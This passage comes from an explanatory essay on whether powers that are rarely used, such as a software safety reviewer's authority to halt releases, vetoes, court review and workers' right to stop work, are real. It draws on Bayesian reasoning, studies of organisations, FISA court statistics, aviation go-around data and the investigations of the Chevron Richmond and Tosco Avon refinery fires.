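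Researchers can also look for a veto's effects in outcomes. One study of federal spending found that the veto gave presidents strong power to hold budgets down but much less power to raise them. Researchers could also measure how often bills become law despite the president's opposition, which should happen less if the president has a working veto. The equivalent for the company is the number of releases that went out over the reviewer's objection.

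These models assume that a veto works, which limits their use as a defence of the reviewer. An American bill dies after a veto unless two-thirds of both houses vote to override it, and members of Congress have seen many bills die this way. The critic, however, doubts that the engineers would obey the reviewer at all. The models show that an effective power can produce a record without halts, but they do not show that this explains the reviewer's record.

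Real people may also use a veto more readily than the models predict. In laboratory games where one person makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to split some money, recipients sometimes reject stingy offers even though accepting would earn them more. Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work on veto games, so it is unclear how far this finding applies to them.

### Structures adopted for appearances

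In a 1977 article, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a less flattering explanation for unused powers. They argued that organisations often adopt a formal structure because outsiders expect it of a properly run organisation. Having the expected departments and procedures helps them attract money, staff and official approval, whether or not the structure improves the work. If the structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation can keep it on paper and carry on as before, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

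The software company might have created its reviewer because large customers ask their suppliers whether they have an independent safety review. The company can truthfully answer yes, and it gains nothing more if the reviewer orders a halt. This could happen without anyone planning to deceive. Meyer and Rowan thought that decoupled organisations avoid inspecting their own work closely and that their members rely on one another's good faith. If that is true of this company, it probably has no figures on whether its safety reviews ever find anything.

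Later research found cases of this kind. James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that many large American corporations that announced programmes to buy back their own shares or tie their chief executives' pay to long-term results did little or nothing to carry them out. With share buybacks, this was more likely where top executives had more power over the board. Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster of 1984. In its early years the programme had no explicit penalties for members who ignored it, and King and Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

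Other firms do carry out what they announce. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised to police their own compliance with clean air law. The plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them closely, and less likely if they had a poor record or had made the promise under an explicit threat of penalties. It therefore seems reasonable to start with more confidence in a reviewer whose work a regulator inspects.

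Decoupling is harder to identify when the policy is a power to halt work. A company that announces a share buyback and buys no shares has plainly not carried it out, but a company whose reviewer halts nothing may have had no reason to halt anything. A role without real authority can also gain it later. Tim Hallett described how a new head caused turmoil at an American primary school by enforcing accountability rules that teachers had long been free to ignore. A new reviewer who enforced the charter as written might have a similar effect.

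### What 40 releases do to the odds

Probability theory can show how much the record should count. Suppose that, before seeing the record, an observer thinks the reviewer's power is equally likely to be real (in the critic's sense of effective) or empty. Assume for now that an empty power never halts a release, so if the power is empty, the chance of no halts in 40 releases is 1.

If a real power would halt 1 release in 20, each release has a 0.95 chance of going out. The chance that all 40 go out is 0.95 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.13. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives the chance that the power is real:

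(0.5 × 0.13) / (0.5 × 0.13 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.11

The record has reduced the observer's confidence that the power is real from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. This is strong evidence for the critic, but it depends on the assumption that a real power would halt 1 release in 20. If the teams adjust their releases in advance, perhaps only 1 in 200 would still need halting. The chance of seeing no halts if the power is real is then 0.82, and the observer's confidence falls only to about 45 per cent. It would take about 410 releases without a halt to bring it down to 11 per cent.

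Halts are also rarer when the reviewer lacks information. Suppose 1 release in 20 is dangerous, but the reviewer learns enough to recognise the danger in only a fifth of those cases. Even a reviewer who was willing to halt releases, and whom everyone would obey, would then halt only 1 release in 100.

| Share of releases that a real power would halt | Chance of no halts in 40 releases | Chance that the power is real |
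|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.13 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.82 | 45% |

All three results are below 50 per cent. Anticipated reactions can explain why there were no halts, but the lack of halts is not itself evidence that the reviewer has real authority. The company needs separate evidence that the teams adjusted their releases.

An observer who doesn't know whether the teams adjust in advance can average the possibilities. If a real power is equally likely to halt 1 release in 20 or 1 in 200, the chance of no halts in 40 releases is about 0.47, and an observer who started at even odds should put the chance that the power is real at about 32 per cent. Someone who started out 90 per cent confident in the reviewer, and expected 1 halt in 20, should still be about 54 per cent confident after the same 40 releases. The critic and the company may therefore still disagree after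 seeing the same record, even if they agree about how often an effective reviewer would act.

A reviewer with no influence over important launches might still be allowed to halt a minor update now and then, so even an empty power may sometimes be used. Suppose a reviewer with an empty power halts 1 release in 100, and one with real power halts 1 in 20. Over 40 releases, the chance of at least one halt is 33 per cent if the power is empty and 87 per cent if it is real. An observer who started from even odds and learned that there had been at least one halt should then be about 72 per cent confident that the power is real. If empty powers were never used, one halt would make the observer certain.

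The calculation also treats the releases as independent. Forty small updates to the same product may all be safe for the same reason, in which case they provide much less evidence than 40 different products would.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

The company probably has better evidence than its count of halts, because each explanation would tend to leave different traces in drafts, messages and incident reports.

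| Explanation | Drafts before review | The reviewer's notes and messages | Dangerous releases that went out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous case arose | Few safety changes | Few serious concerns | None |
| Teams adjusted in advance | Risky features removed or whole proposals withdrawn, with mentions of the reviewer | Early warnings, informal objections and conditions that teams met | Few |
| The reviewer did not dare | Few changes made because of the reviewer | Private doubts followed by approval | Some |
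| Engineers would have ignored an order | Few changes made because of the reviewer | Requests and conditions that teams disregarded | Some |

Conditions on approval are particularly useful evidence because they test on a small scale whether teams obey a reviewer. A reviewer might approve a release provided that the team first limits it to 1,000 customers. If the team does so to its own disadvantage, it has followed an instruction it disliked. If it releases the software to everyone and nobody complains, a formal halt would probably have failed too.

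A changed draft is weaker evidence of a reviewer's power if the team had several reasons to change it. Lukes discusses cases in which two people each do enough to change someone's behaviour, so that it would have changed even if only one of them had acted. A team might drop a feature because both the reviewer and the company's lawyers would have objected. The reviewer's power could still be real, but the team would have dropped the feature without it. Messages in which the team gave its reasons at the time are better evidence than explanations managers offer after someone has questioned the reviewer's role.

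One release that went out despite a known danger can be stronger evidence than all the others together. Suppose an effective reviewer would have halted it with a probability of 0.8, and it would certainly have gone out if the power were empty. An observer who was 45 per cent confident after the 40 releases that the power was real should then drop to about 14 per cent. This holds only if the reviewer knew about the danger at the time. A fault that nobody could have found before the release is weak evidence about the reviewer's courage or the engineers' obedience.

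Evidence that teams adjust their plans because of the reviewer can move the observer just as far in the other direction. Suppose instead that the observer finds messages showing that several teams dropped features because of the reviewer, and judges such messages six times as likely if the power is real as if it is not. The observer's confidence that the power is real would then rise from 45 to about 83 per cent.

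### The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows that how often a power seems to be used depends on what people count. Its eleven judges decide in secret whether to approve or refuse certain government surveillance for foreign intelligence. Critics have long called the court a rubber stamp because it almost never refuses a final application.

A letter to Congress from the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) contains two very different counts for 2025. The government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them, modifying the orders in eight, or about 3 per cent. But the government normally has to submit a proposed version at least a week earlier. The courts' own administrators counted from that stage and found 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches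 or both. The court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, so it changed or refused about 39 per cent.

The difference comes from the review that takes place between the proposed and final applications. Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, explained in letters to Congress that a staff lawyer first reviews the proposal, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge then usually indicates whether the application is likely to succeed. The government can add information, accept conditions, ask for a hearing or give up. If it gives up before filing a final version, no refusal appears in the Justice Department's count of final applications.

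Walton reported that the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters in the summer of 2013. He cautioned that the changes came out of informal conversations, so whether the court alone had caused a change could be a matter of judgement. Another former presiding judge, James Boasberg, later said that the court required the government to modify about 20 per cent of applications. In remarks reported in Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*, he gave the example of asking how the government knew that a target, and not his wife, would be using a computer.

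The court's defenders take these figures as evidence of anticipated reactions and bargaining, but sceptics were not persuaded. HuffPost's *FISA Court* pointed out that if the court changed about a quarter of applications, it approved the other three-quarters unchanged. KBIA (2013) noted that court staff might meet government lawyers two or three times a week, which could look like working "hand in glove" with them. The court might use these meetings to enforce its standards, or it might come to share the government's outlook through them, and a count of changes cannot show which.

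The size of the changes also matters. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified if the court shortens the surveillance, changes the description of a target, alters the rules for handling information about Americans or adds a duty to report back. Some of these changes protect people much more than others. But the count leaves out cases in which the government only added facts to its application after the court raised questions, so it misses some of the court's influence.

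A rising rate of modification is also hard to interpret. The court modified orders in about 21 per cent of applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both in 2024, and in 32 per cent in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have submitted weaker applications. An agency that expects a judge to shorten an order might also ask for a longer one than it needs.

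Walton compared his court with the ordinary courts that approve wiretaps in criminal cases. Those courts refused only five of 13,593 applications between 2008 and 2012, a lower refusal rate than his own court's even when only final applications are counted. This makes it harder to treat a low refusal rate as a failing specific to the secret court. But a defendant in a criminal trial can often challenge a wiretap afterwards, while most targets of intelligence surveillance never learn of it, so a mistaken approval by the secret court is less likely to come to light.

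The court has shown that it will refuse and that the government will change course. In 2009, after the government disclosed that the National Security Agency had broken the rules for searching its database of Americans' phone records, Walton ordered the agency to get the court's approval for each search, except in emergencies. ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, published an opinion from January of that year in which the court refused a proposed surveillance technique because it did not meet legal requirements.

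Some approvals count against the court. It repeatedly authorised bulk collection of those phone records, although Walton described its review of such applications as more exacting than usual. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute behind the programme had never permitted it. The surveillance court also approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in them, and the department conceded that the last two lacked sufficient grounds. The judges relied on what the government told them, and nobody represented Page.

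## How often workers use the right to stop work

Hardly anyone records the dangerous jobs that workers could have stopped but didn't, so researchers have used surveys, focus groups and months of riding along with repair crews. Some found that workers stop jobs almost daily, while others found that they keep working despite most dangers. The findings differ partly because "stopping work" can mean anything from speaking to a colleague to shutting down a refinery.

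### What happens when somebody stops a job

Most stop-work policies follow the same sequence: stop, notify, correct, resume. The policy at Berkeley Lab, an American government research laboratory, is fairly typical. Anyone who sees an imminent danger asks everybody involved to stop, warns people nearby and makes the area as safe as they can. They then tell their manager and a central operations desk. The managers responsible for the work investigate, with help from the lab's safety staff if they want it, and correct any hazard they confirm. Work resumes once the managers have checked the correction, briefed the people affected and agreed with the safety staff that it can restart.

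The lab distinguishes this procedure from a "pause", which needs no approval to end. If one researcher is worried about what another is doing, the two can stop, talk it over and carry on without telling a manager. A count of the lab's formal stoppages would therefore leave out every pause.

Some policies add duties for the worker or the employer. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Who can cease work?*, workers who stop must tell the employer as soon as possible and stay available for suitable alternative work. The American offshore rule in the eCFR requires a written record of each decision to resume work. Delaware City Refining and its union agreed to record every stoppage in an electronic reporting system, train all employees in the process yearly and give them wallet cards explaining it. Such records can show how often workers formally stopped work, but not how often someone saw a danger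 and kept working.

Stop-work policies are common in oil, gas, chemicals and other dangerous industries. BP and the Southern Company, an American energy supplier, both have them. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's largest trade association, maintains that all workers in the industry have stop-work authority. The United Steelworkers point out that the institute offers no evidence for this, and that there are few studies of such programmes in the United States.

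### What workers say they do

In 2010 the RAD Group, a training and consulting firm, surveyed more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries, about two-thirds of them in oil and gas services. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues, members of the firm, reported in *A Study of Safety Intervention* (EHS Today, 2011) that 97 per cent of respondents said their company had a policy allowing them to stop work when they saw something unsafe. But respondents said they intervened in only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts and conditions they saw, or about 1.2 interventions a week for every three unsafe acts.

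The survey also asked people why they usually kept quiet. About a quarter said the other person would become angry or defensive, and about a fifth said speaking up would make no difference. These reasons are milder than some on the United Steelworkers' list, such as fear of dismissal. This may be because the survey asked about correcting a colleague, while the union is also worried about workers who need to shut down a whole unit against their managers' wishes.

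The 39 per cent figure is a consultancy's estimate based on respondents' own reports. Respondents may have forgotten dangers they let pass, or counted a friendly remark as an intervention, and they could not report dangers they never noticed. The survey also gives only weak support to the firm's conclusion that workers need to get better at confronting one another. Respondents said people reacted angrily to about one intervention in six. The firm inferred from this that those who feared anger had experienced it before, but they might equally have heard about it from others or disliked arguments.

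Respondents said they intervened more often, in 62 per cent of cases, when they also documented the unsafe act on a card for their company's safety programme. Filling in a card may encourage people to speak up, but it is just as possible that they mostly fill in cards about problems they have already dealt with.

### Why permission may not be enough

If nearly everyone has permission to stop work, something else must explain why people don't. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) asked ten focus groups of liquefied petroleum gas workers in various roles what made it easier or harder to stop an unsafe task.

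Workers found it harder to stop when they feared how others would react, doubted that others would believe them, or disagreed with colleagues about how risky the job was. Job security and experience also affected whether they would speak up, and having to justify the decision could put them off. Support from managers and their own team made stopping easier. A specific procedure or written authority to stop also helped, because workers could cite it as their reason, though it was not always enough.

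Weber and colleagues concluded that stopping work depends on more than individual workers' willingness, and that an authority to stop needs a supporting "stop work environment". The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on focus groups, which are better at finding reasons than at measuring how much each one matters. David Provan, one of the researchers, later acknowledged in "How are stop work decisions made?", an episode of the podcast *The Safety of Work*, that they had never watched anyone decide to stop.

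A small study from Western Canada suggests that formal procedures can put people off stopping work. For his master's thesis, *Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work*, Greenshields (2017) interviewed six people with experience of dangerous industries. He found that formal schemes became counterproductive because they brought bureaucracy and the possibility of a reprimand. People instead stopped unsafe work informally, for example by telling a colleague that they were in the line of fire. Even this carried some risk, since the organisation might record the conversation as a near miss.

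Six interviews cannot show how common this is, but they suggest another explanation for why the construction safety manager could not recall a single stoppage in about ten years. His workers may have been interrupting one another every day without ever formally stopping work.

### Handing a job back

The best evidence on how workers stop work day to day comes from an Australian research team's observations at a water utility. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) reports on three months that Jop Havinga spent there studying how the company's safety management system affected front-line work. When he overheard two fairly new operators discussing which jobs they should hand over to someone else, he realised that he had been watching people stop work all along.

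The paper relies mostly on Havinga's time with six maintenance crews, made up of ten operators, who repaired burst mains, leaks and faulty valves. Some crews were a single operator with a truck of tools, while others had two people and an excavator. A central scheduling office sent them to jobs, often based on a vague report from a member of the public. Havinga sat in the passenger seat during their shifts, asked questions between jobs, and later interviewed supervisors and others to check what he had seen.

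Havinga and colleagues counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing a job at the planned time with its usual members, even if it then went ahead. By this measure stopping was routine, and workers stopped at least one job on more than half of the days Havinga observed. Single operators handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, in several cases after only looking at the site. Two-person crews also handed back some jobs without starting them, but never one they had partly finished.

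The crews handed jobs back because another crew had better equipment or more people, because the work would outlast their shift, or because it would cut off many customers' water around dinner time. They did not think of these as safety decisions, but several also made the work safer. An operator who turns down a long job at the end of a shift avoids doing it while exhausted, even if the only reason he gives is lack of time.

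Written procedures had much less direct effect. Before certain hazardous activities, the crews had to complete a checklist on a tablet. The company expected them to cancel the job if they could not meet a requirement and had no special permission to continue. All but one crew said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained an impossible requirement. Some ticked the impossible items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross, but they then did the work in much the same way.

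Havinga saw only one stop that he could link to a checklist. An operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor, and he rang the scheduling office and his supervisor to say he needed a rail observer. This requirement was on the checklist, but he knew it without opening the checklist. Stopping was useful here because a crew could do the job more safely with an observer. If a crew handed over a job because of an impossible checklist item, the next crew would only face the same item.

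### Why an easy handover mattered

A worker who uses their permission to stop may still face an unfinished job, an annoyed supervisor and a waiting customer. The water crews could pass the job to the scheduling office, which would send somebody better equipped. The office often expected this. When a report from the public was vague, both the office and the crew might assume that the first visit would only show what the job needed.

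Crews that handed over a job also did not have to convince anyone that they were right to stop. They told the office what the next crew would need. They did not need anyone else to obey them either, because an operator who hands back his own job only has to stop working on it. In the game with two teams, an order to halt failed if either team ignored it.

Permission to stop work still mattered because operators trusted it. One operator dismissed "zero harm" as a motto but said people did stop when they felt unsafe, and that others took them seriously. Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue and had not been punished. Evidence from one site cannot show whether crews would have handed over so many jobs if supervisors had questioned each handover.

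The crews found it harder to stop when handing over the job would cause more problems. They disliked leaving a hole half dug, since someone would have to fill it and dig it again, or leave it open as a danger to the public. They felt more pressure to continue if customers had no water. At the most remote depot, where people heard what happened to the jobs they handed over, crews spoke more often of the extra work that handovers caused. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, crews carried on after talking to the scheduling office.

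The rate of stopping is high partly because the study defined stopping broadly. Leaving a noisy repair until morning so that the neighbours can sleep would count as a stop-work decision, though it hardly tests a crew's authority. The study also did not count the dangerous jobs that crews continued, or measure whether handing jobs over prevented injuries.

Findings from one utility may be hard to generalise. Its crews worked far from their supervisors and knew more about each job than anyone at the office. Planning was split between the operators, their supervisors and the schedulers. Havinga thought this made stopping easier than it would be for a worker facing the one supervisor who had assigned the job. On the podcast The Safety of Work, he said that every organisation probably has some very difficult stop-work decisions too, but argued that safety experts had overlooked the easy ones.

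### Landings that pilots should abandon

Airlines can compare the number of stops with the number of occasions that called for one, which the water utility study could not do. In a go-around, a pilot breaks off a landing, climbs away and tries again. Airline policies generally require a go-around if the approach is not "stable" by a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. A stable aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its wheels and flaps in position. Aircraft record these things in flight, so an airline can check afterwards which approaches were unstable and whether the pilots went around.

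Pilots usually land even when their approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, put unstable approaches at 3.5 to 4 per cent of all approaches and found that only about 3 per cent of the unstable ones ended in a go-around. At the higher figure, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, of which pilots would abandon about 12 and land the rest.

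Little seems to have changed since. *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a commentary in the aviation magazine AIN, still gives a range of 3 to 5 per cent and calls the problem decades old. In August 2026 the British regulator warned that pilots were landing from unstable approaches more often.

Go-around policies usually require pilots to go around, so most of those 388 landings would be breaches of a rule as well as unused opportunities to stop. Under the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a captain may still land if a specific hazard makes going around the greater risk, but not because of a tight schedule or unease about the manoeuvre.

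Fear of punishment explains little of this. The Presage Group, a consultancy, surveyed 2,340 pilots for the same project. In the past five years, about half had experienced both a go-around and an unstable approach that continued to a landing. The researchers randomly chose which of the two events each of these pilots should describe.

| | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable approach they continued |
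|---|---|---|
| Judged the instability risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Were confident in their ability to fly a go-around (out of 6) | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Felt afterwards that they had made the right decision (out of 6) | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Said their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Said their company reprimands pilots for landing from an unstable approach | 50% | 45% |

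Hardly any of these pilots expected to get into trouble for going around, and both groups were equally confident that they could do it. But the groups differed greatly in how dangerous the approach had seemed to them. Colleagues may also have influenced the decision. Across the whole survey, 56 per cent of pilots who described a go-around remembered somebody prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 per cent of those who described continuing.

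The random choice made the two groups of pilots comparable, but the approaches they described still differed. Pilots describing go-arounds were more likely to report wind shear and poor visibility, so some of those approaches may have been more dangerous. Memory could also widen the gap, since an approach probably seems less alarming after a smooth landing.

Pilots who land safely after unstable approaches may also wrongly conclude that the rule against continuing them is too strict. The UK Civil Aviation Authority estimates that a continued unstable approach is 80 to 100 times more likely than a stable one to lead to an adverse event, most often a hard or deep landing or a tail strike. If the chance were 1 in 20,000 after a stable approach and 1 in 200 after an unstable one, a pilot who continued 40 unstable approaches would still have about an 82 per cent chance of having no adverse event.

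Pilots may be partly right about the rule. Blajev and Curtis accept that some unstable approaches carry very little risk and that the criteria may encourage unnecessary go-arounds. Going around is also dangerous, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits, in one go-around out of ten. But the rule would have to be very bad to justify how rarely pilots follow it. If only a tenth of unstable approaches called for a go-around, and pilots never abandoned any of the others, a go-around rate of 3 per cent would mean that they abandoned only three in ten of those they should have.

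The exact percentage of unstable approaches that end in a go-around depends on what an airline or regulator counts as unstable. The American regulator's database counts an approach as unstable only if it breaks more than two limits, or breaks them below 500 feet, while most airline policies require a go-around after a single breach. A couple of airlines told the project off the record that their pilots complied almost every time. If that is true, the usual rate of 3 per cent is avoidable.

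Managers elsewhere seem to have paid little attention. Blajev and Curtis also invited airline managers to take a survey, but only 164 of the 880 people who visited the site completed it. The researchers took this as a sign of disengagement, although busy managers ignore many surveys. Stronger evidence is that about half of the pilots in the table did not think their company reprimanded anyone for breaking the rule.

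### The cord on the assembly line

On many car assembly lines, a worker who cannot finish a task properly can pull a cord or press a button to light a signal, called an andon, and a team leader comes to help. In Toyota's version, the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that section, and stops only if the problem remains. Most pulls therefore do not stop the line, and a count of pulls mainly measures how often workers ask for help.

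According to a widely repeated comparison from 2007 press coverage, workers at Toyota's factory in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while workers at a Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it about twice a week. The ratio of 1,000 to 1 should not be taken literally without knowing how many people worked at each plant and what each plant counted as a pull.

If the Ford figure is even roughly right, though, it is hard to explain by a lack of problems. If 1,000 workers each had trouble with one task a week, two pulls a week would mean they used the cord for 1 problem in 500. A software reviewer might go through 40 releases without finding one dangerous enough to halt, but people fitting thousands of parts to trucks run into small faults all the time.

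Another car plant, in Fremont, California, gives a rough idea of how much the response to a pull matters. General Motors closed it in 1982 after years of poor quality and bad labour relations. It reopened in 1984 as a joint venture managed by Toyota, with a workforce drawn largely from the old one. John Shook, who had helped Toyota set up the venture, wrote in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* in 2010 that managers promised workers that a team leader would come to help within one job cycle, about a minute. Many of the workers GM had found difficult now used the cord, and quality improved greatly. Toyota also changed training, job security and managers' behaviour, so the cord does not account for all of the improvement.

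The team leader, like the water utility's scheduling office, gives the worker a way to finish the job. A pilot who abandons a landing gets no such help, because the same crew has to fly another approach, with less fuel and a later arrival.

### Stops that are rare and expensive

The United Steelworkers say that workers are especially reluctant to shut down a major refinery unit whose processes connect with others, because a shutdown can be expensive or at least seem so. Workers often have to decide during an emergency, with little time to think. The union's account is based on its experience with members, not on a count of such decisions.

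Watching people work is a poor way to find these cases. Ten operators observed for three months would provide at most two and a half years of working time. If a worker meets a danger that justifies an expensive shutdown once in 20 years, a researcher who followed all ten throughout would have only about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one. Havinga had to divide his time between crews, so his chance would have been lower.

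A large survey covers more of these occasions, but they may barely affect its average. At the same rate, the RAD Group's 2,600 respondents would have met about 130 of them in a year, and seen about 400,000 unsafe acts, at three a week each. If they had kept quiet on all 130 occasions, the overall rate of intervention would still have been 39 per cent. A survey would be more useful here if it asked people about the most expensive job they had ever thought of stopping and what they did.

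The studies also don't show whether stopping small jobs makes workers more willing to stop large ones, because none followed the same workers from routine stops to an expensive one. Practice might help, since a worker whose colleagues have often listened has reason to expect that they will listen again. But a manager who never questions a delayed pipe repair may behave differently when a stoppage costs millions.

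Accident investigators examine expensive decisions closely, as they did after the 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. But they mostly study cases where work continued, because they have no accident to investigate when a shutdown prevents one.

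## Accidents in which the right to stop work was not invoked

A workplace with a stop-work policy can still have an accident because nobody recognised the danger, somebody voiced a concern without ordering a stop, or a superior overruled an order to stop. Only the last case directly tests whether other people would obey the order. Investigators have published detailed accounts of two Californian refinery fires and an offshore oil well blowout, each of which involved a different failure.

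### The leak at Richmond

On the afternoon of 6 August 2012, an operator making routine checks at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle in the unit that distils crude oil. Oil was dripping from an insulated pipe 14 feet up. Staff had no way to isolate the pipe from the rest of the unit, so they could either clamp the leak while oil flowed through the pipe or shut the whole unit down.

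The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the next few hours in *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015). A supervisor and the shift team leader thought the leak was serious but did not justify a shutdown. They called the refinery's own fire department, and about 40 people gathered at the pipe. Inspectors told them that corrosion was thinning the pipe, but that recent measurements showed it would last until 2016. Nobody had measured the leaking section, which had corroded much faster. The group concluded that something local, such as rubbing against a support, had probably made a small hole, and decided to strip off the insulation to look.

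Firefighters first pulled at the insulation with a long hooked pole, but the pipe moved, and the group decided this was too dangerous. Contractors then built a scaffold so firefighters could cut the covering away by hand. White vapour came out as they worked, and oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Hose crews put out the fire and then used jets of water to knock off more insulation. By then oil was spraying from the pipe, and several managers decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours.

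The pipe ruptured before they could do so. A cloud of hot vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes later. All 19 survived, including a firefighter who escaped through the flames from a burning fire engine. About 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment. The Board concluded that an earlier decision would have left enough time for an emergency shutdown, or at least for removing the liquid from the pipe.

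Chevron's policy established "the responsibility and authority of any individual to stop work" if an unsafe act or condition could lead to an undesirable event. Some of those present later told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that they had been uneasy about stripping the insulation, and some had recommended a shutdown, but none formally invoked the policy. One employee had said that the unit should shut down if nobody could isolate the pipe. "Once I gave my opinion, I walked away," said the employee, who left the decision to the head operator.

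Another employee suggested stopping the job and rethinking it, because the leak might be higher up than the group believed. The managers present replied, "This is an emergency. We need it done right now." Everybody else seemed to agree, so the employee gave up, not wanting to "take any flack for stopping the job myself".

Both employees had the power to stop work but acted as if they could only advise. The managers could turn down a suggestion without breaking the policy, but a formal order would have forced them to comply or openly override it. Their reply gave the employee good reason to expect that they would override an order, though it doesn't prove that they would have.

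In April 2010, another pipe at the refinery had leaked hot jet fuel. Operators expressed serious concerns about keeping the unit running, but it ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse.

Some people at Richmond recognised enough of the danger to object but did not use their power to stop work, while others at the scene didn't know enough to object. Some firefighters believed that the oil was at about 130°F, when it was actually close to 640°F, hot enough to catch fire without a spark. The Board thought that some of them would probably have raised concerns if they had known.

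### Why shutting down a unit was different

According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, workers at Richmond had used the same policy successfully for routine hazards, such as when people skipped a step in a procedure, wore the wrong protective equipment, worked in unsafe weather or took too few precautions at height.

These hazards are usually easy to check. Anyone can see whether a worker is wearing a harness, and putting one on takes a few minutes. But Chevron had no written criteria for when a leak required a shutdown until after the fire. An employee who wanted to shut down the crude unit had to argue, in front of managers and inspectors, that the leak was worse than the inspectors' data suggested. If the employee was wrong, the refinery would have lost hours of production over a small hole.

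The meaning of "stop work" is also unclear here. A firefighter could stop stripping the insulation by putting down the tools, but oil would have continued to leak. Shutting down the unit meant ending an operation that had begun long before anyone noticed a puddle. The Board assumed that the policy allowed any individual to require a shutdown. The employee who left the decision to the head operator may have read it more narrowly, and California's later refinery rule does reserve the order to shut down for the operator in charge.

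The Board also suggested that groupthink, in which people keep their doubts to themselves to fit in with a group, can hinder decisions like this one. That may explain why so few people objected, but it fits the two employees less well, because both voiced their doubts, though they didn't persist when others disagreed.

Staff surveys before the fire had found a similar reluctance. In 2008, 95 per cent of the operators and mechanics surveyed said they would like to stop anybody's unsafe work at any time, but only 68 per cent said they did so. By 2010, the proportion who thought stopping work could get people into trouble had risen from 7 to 12 per cent.

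The Board also treated a fall among managers and engineers as statistically significant. In 2008, 77 per cent of them said they would stop anybody at any time, compared with 64 per cent in 2010. But the 2008 figure comes from only 47 people, and if nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in nine. The evidence that operators and mechanics became more afraid of getting into trouble is stronger, since chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 60. These questions concerned unsafe work in general, so people who would readily have stopped a colleague working without a harness might still have hesitated to shut down a unit.

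### Thirteen days at Tosco Avon

In February 1999, another fire killed four men at the Tosco Corporation's Avon refinery in nearby Martinez. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Fire Incident* (2001) traces it to a pinhole leak that staff had found 13 days earlier. The leaking pipe was attached to a hot distillation tower and carried naphtha, a highly flammable liquid similar to petrol. Inspectors found severe corrosion, and supervisors decided to replace much of the pipe while the unit kept running.

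Over the next 13 days, workers tried and failed seven times to drain the pipe. The leak came back three times, a sign that the valves meant to isolate the pipe did not close properly. On 17 February two operators discussed these problems with their supervisors and proposed shutting down the unit for the repair, but the supervisors scheduled the work with the unit running.

Tosco classed the work as low-risk, so a unit operator could authorise it alone. The operator could also prevent the work from starting by refusing to sign the permit, which the company's procedures required. But the permit for 23 February covered both draining the pipe and removing it, so one signature authorised the removal before anyone had managed to drain the pipe.

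That morning the maintenance supervisor tapped on the pipe and decided from the sound that the liquid was below where he wanted to cut. The operator disagreed and said that workers should remove the naphtha first. The workers cut the pipe anyway. The supervisor later denied being there or ordering this first cut, but the Board found that other witnesses and the site's records contradicted him.

After a second cut began to leak, the supervisor told workers to drain the pipe by loosening a joint lower down, and they caught the naphtha in an open plastic pan. As the level in the pipe fell, pressure from the running unit pushed naphtha out of the end they had already cut. It ignited, probably on the hot tower, where workers were standing up to 112 feet above the ground.

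The staff at Avon recognised much more of the danger than those at Richmond. They knew that the pipe contained naphtha and that they couldn't drain it. The Militant, a socialist newspaper, reported that the operator whom Tosco blamed for the fire said the company had overruled his efforts to enforce safe procedures. If so, this was close to an overruled order, but the Board's report mentions no formal order to stop, only a proposal and an argument. It also records that when the shift supervisor phoned the operator before the pipe work began to ask about problems in the unit, the operator said there were none.

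This answer could mean that the operator wasn't very worried, or that he didn't expect the supervisor to help. A draft report by consultants who studied the refinery after the fire gives some support to the second explanation. It found that communication about safety between ranks often broke down or got blocked (Los Angeles Times, 1999). A union representative told the newspaper that the disputes were not between the union and management in general.

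### The Safety Board's argument

Tosco's managers told investigators that workers had the authority to stop unsafe work and should have stopped this job. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that stop-work authority was desirable if companies properly encouraged it, but less effective at preventing accidents than good planning.

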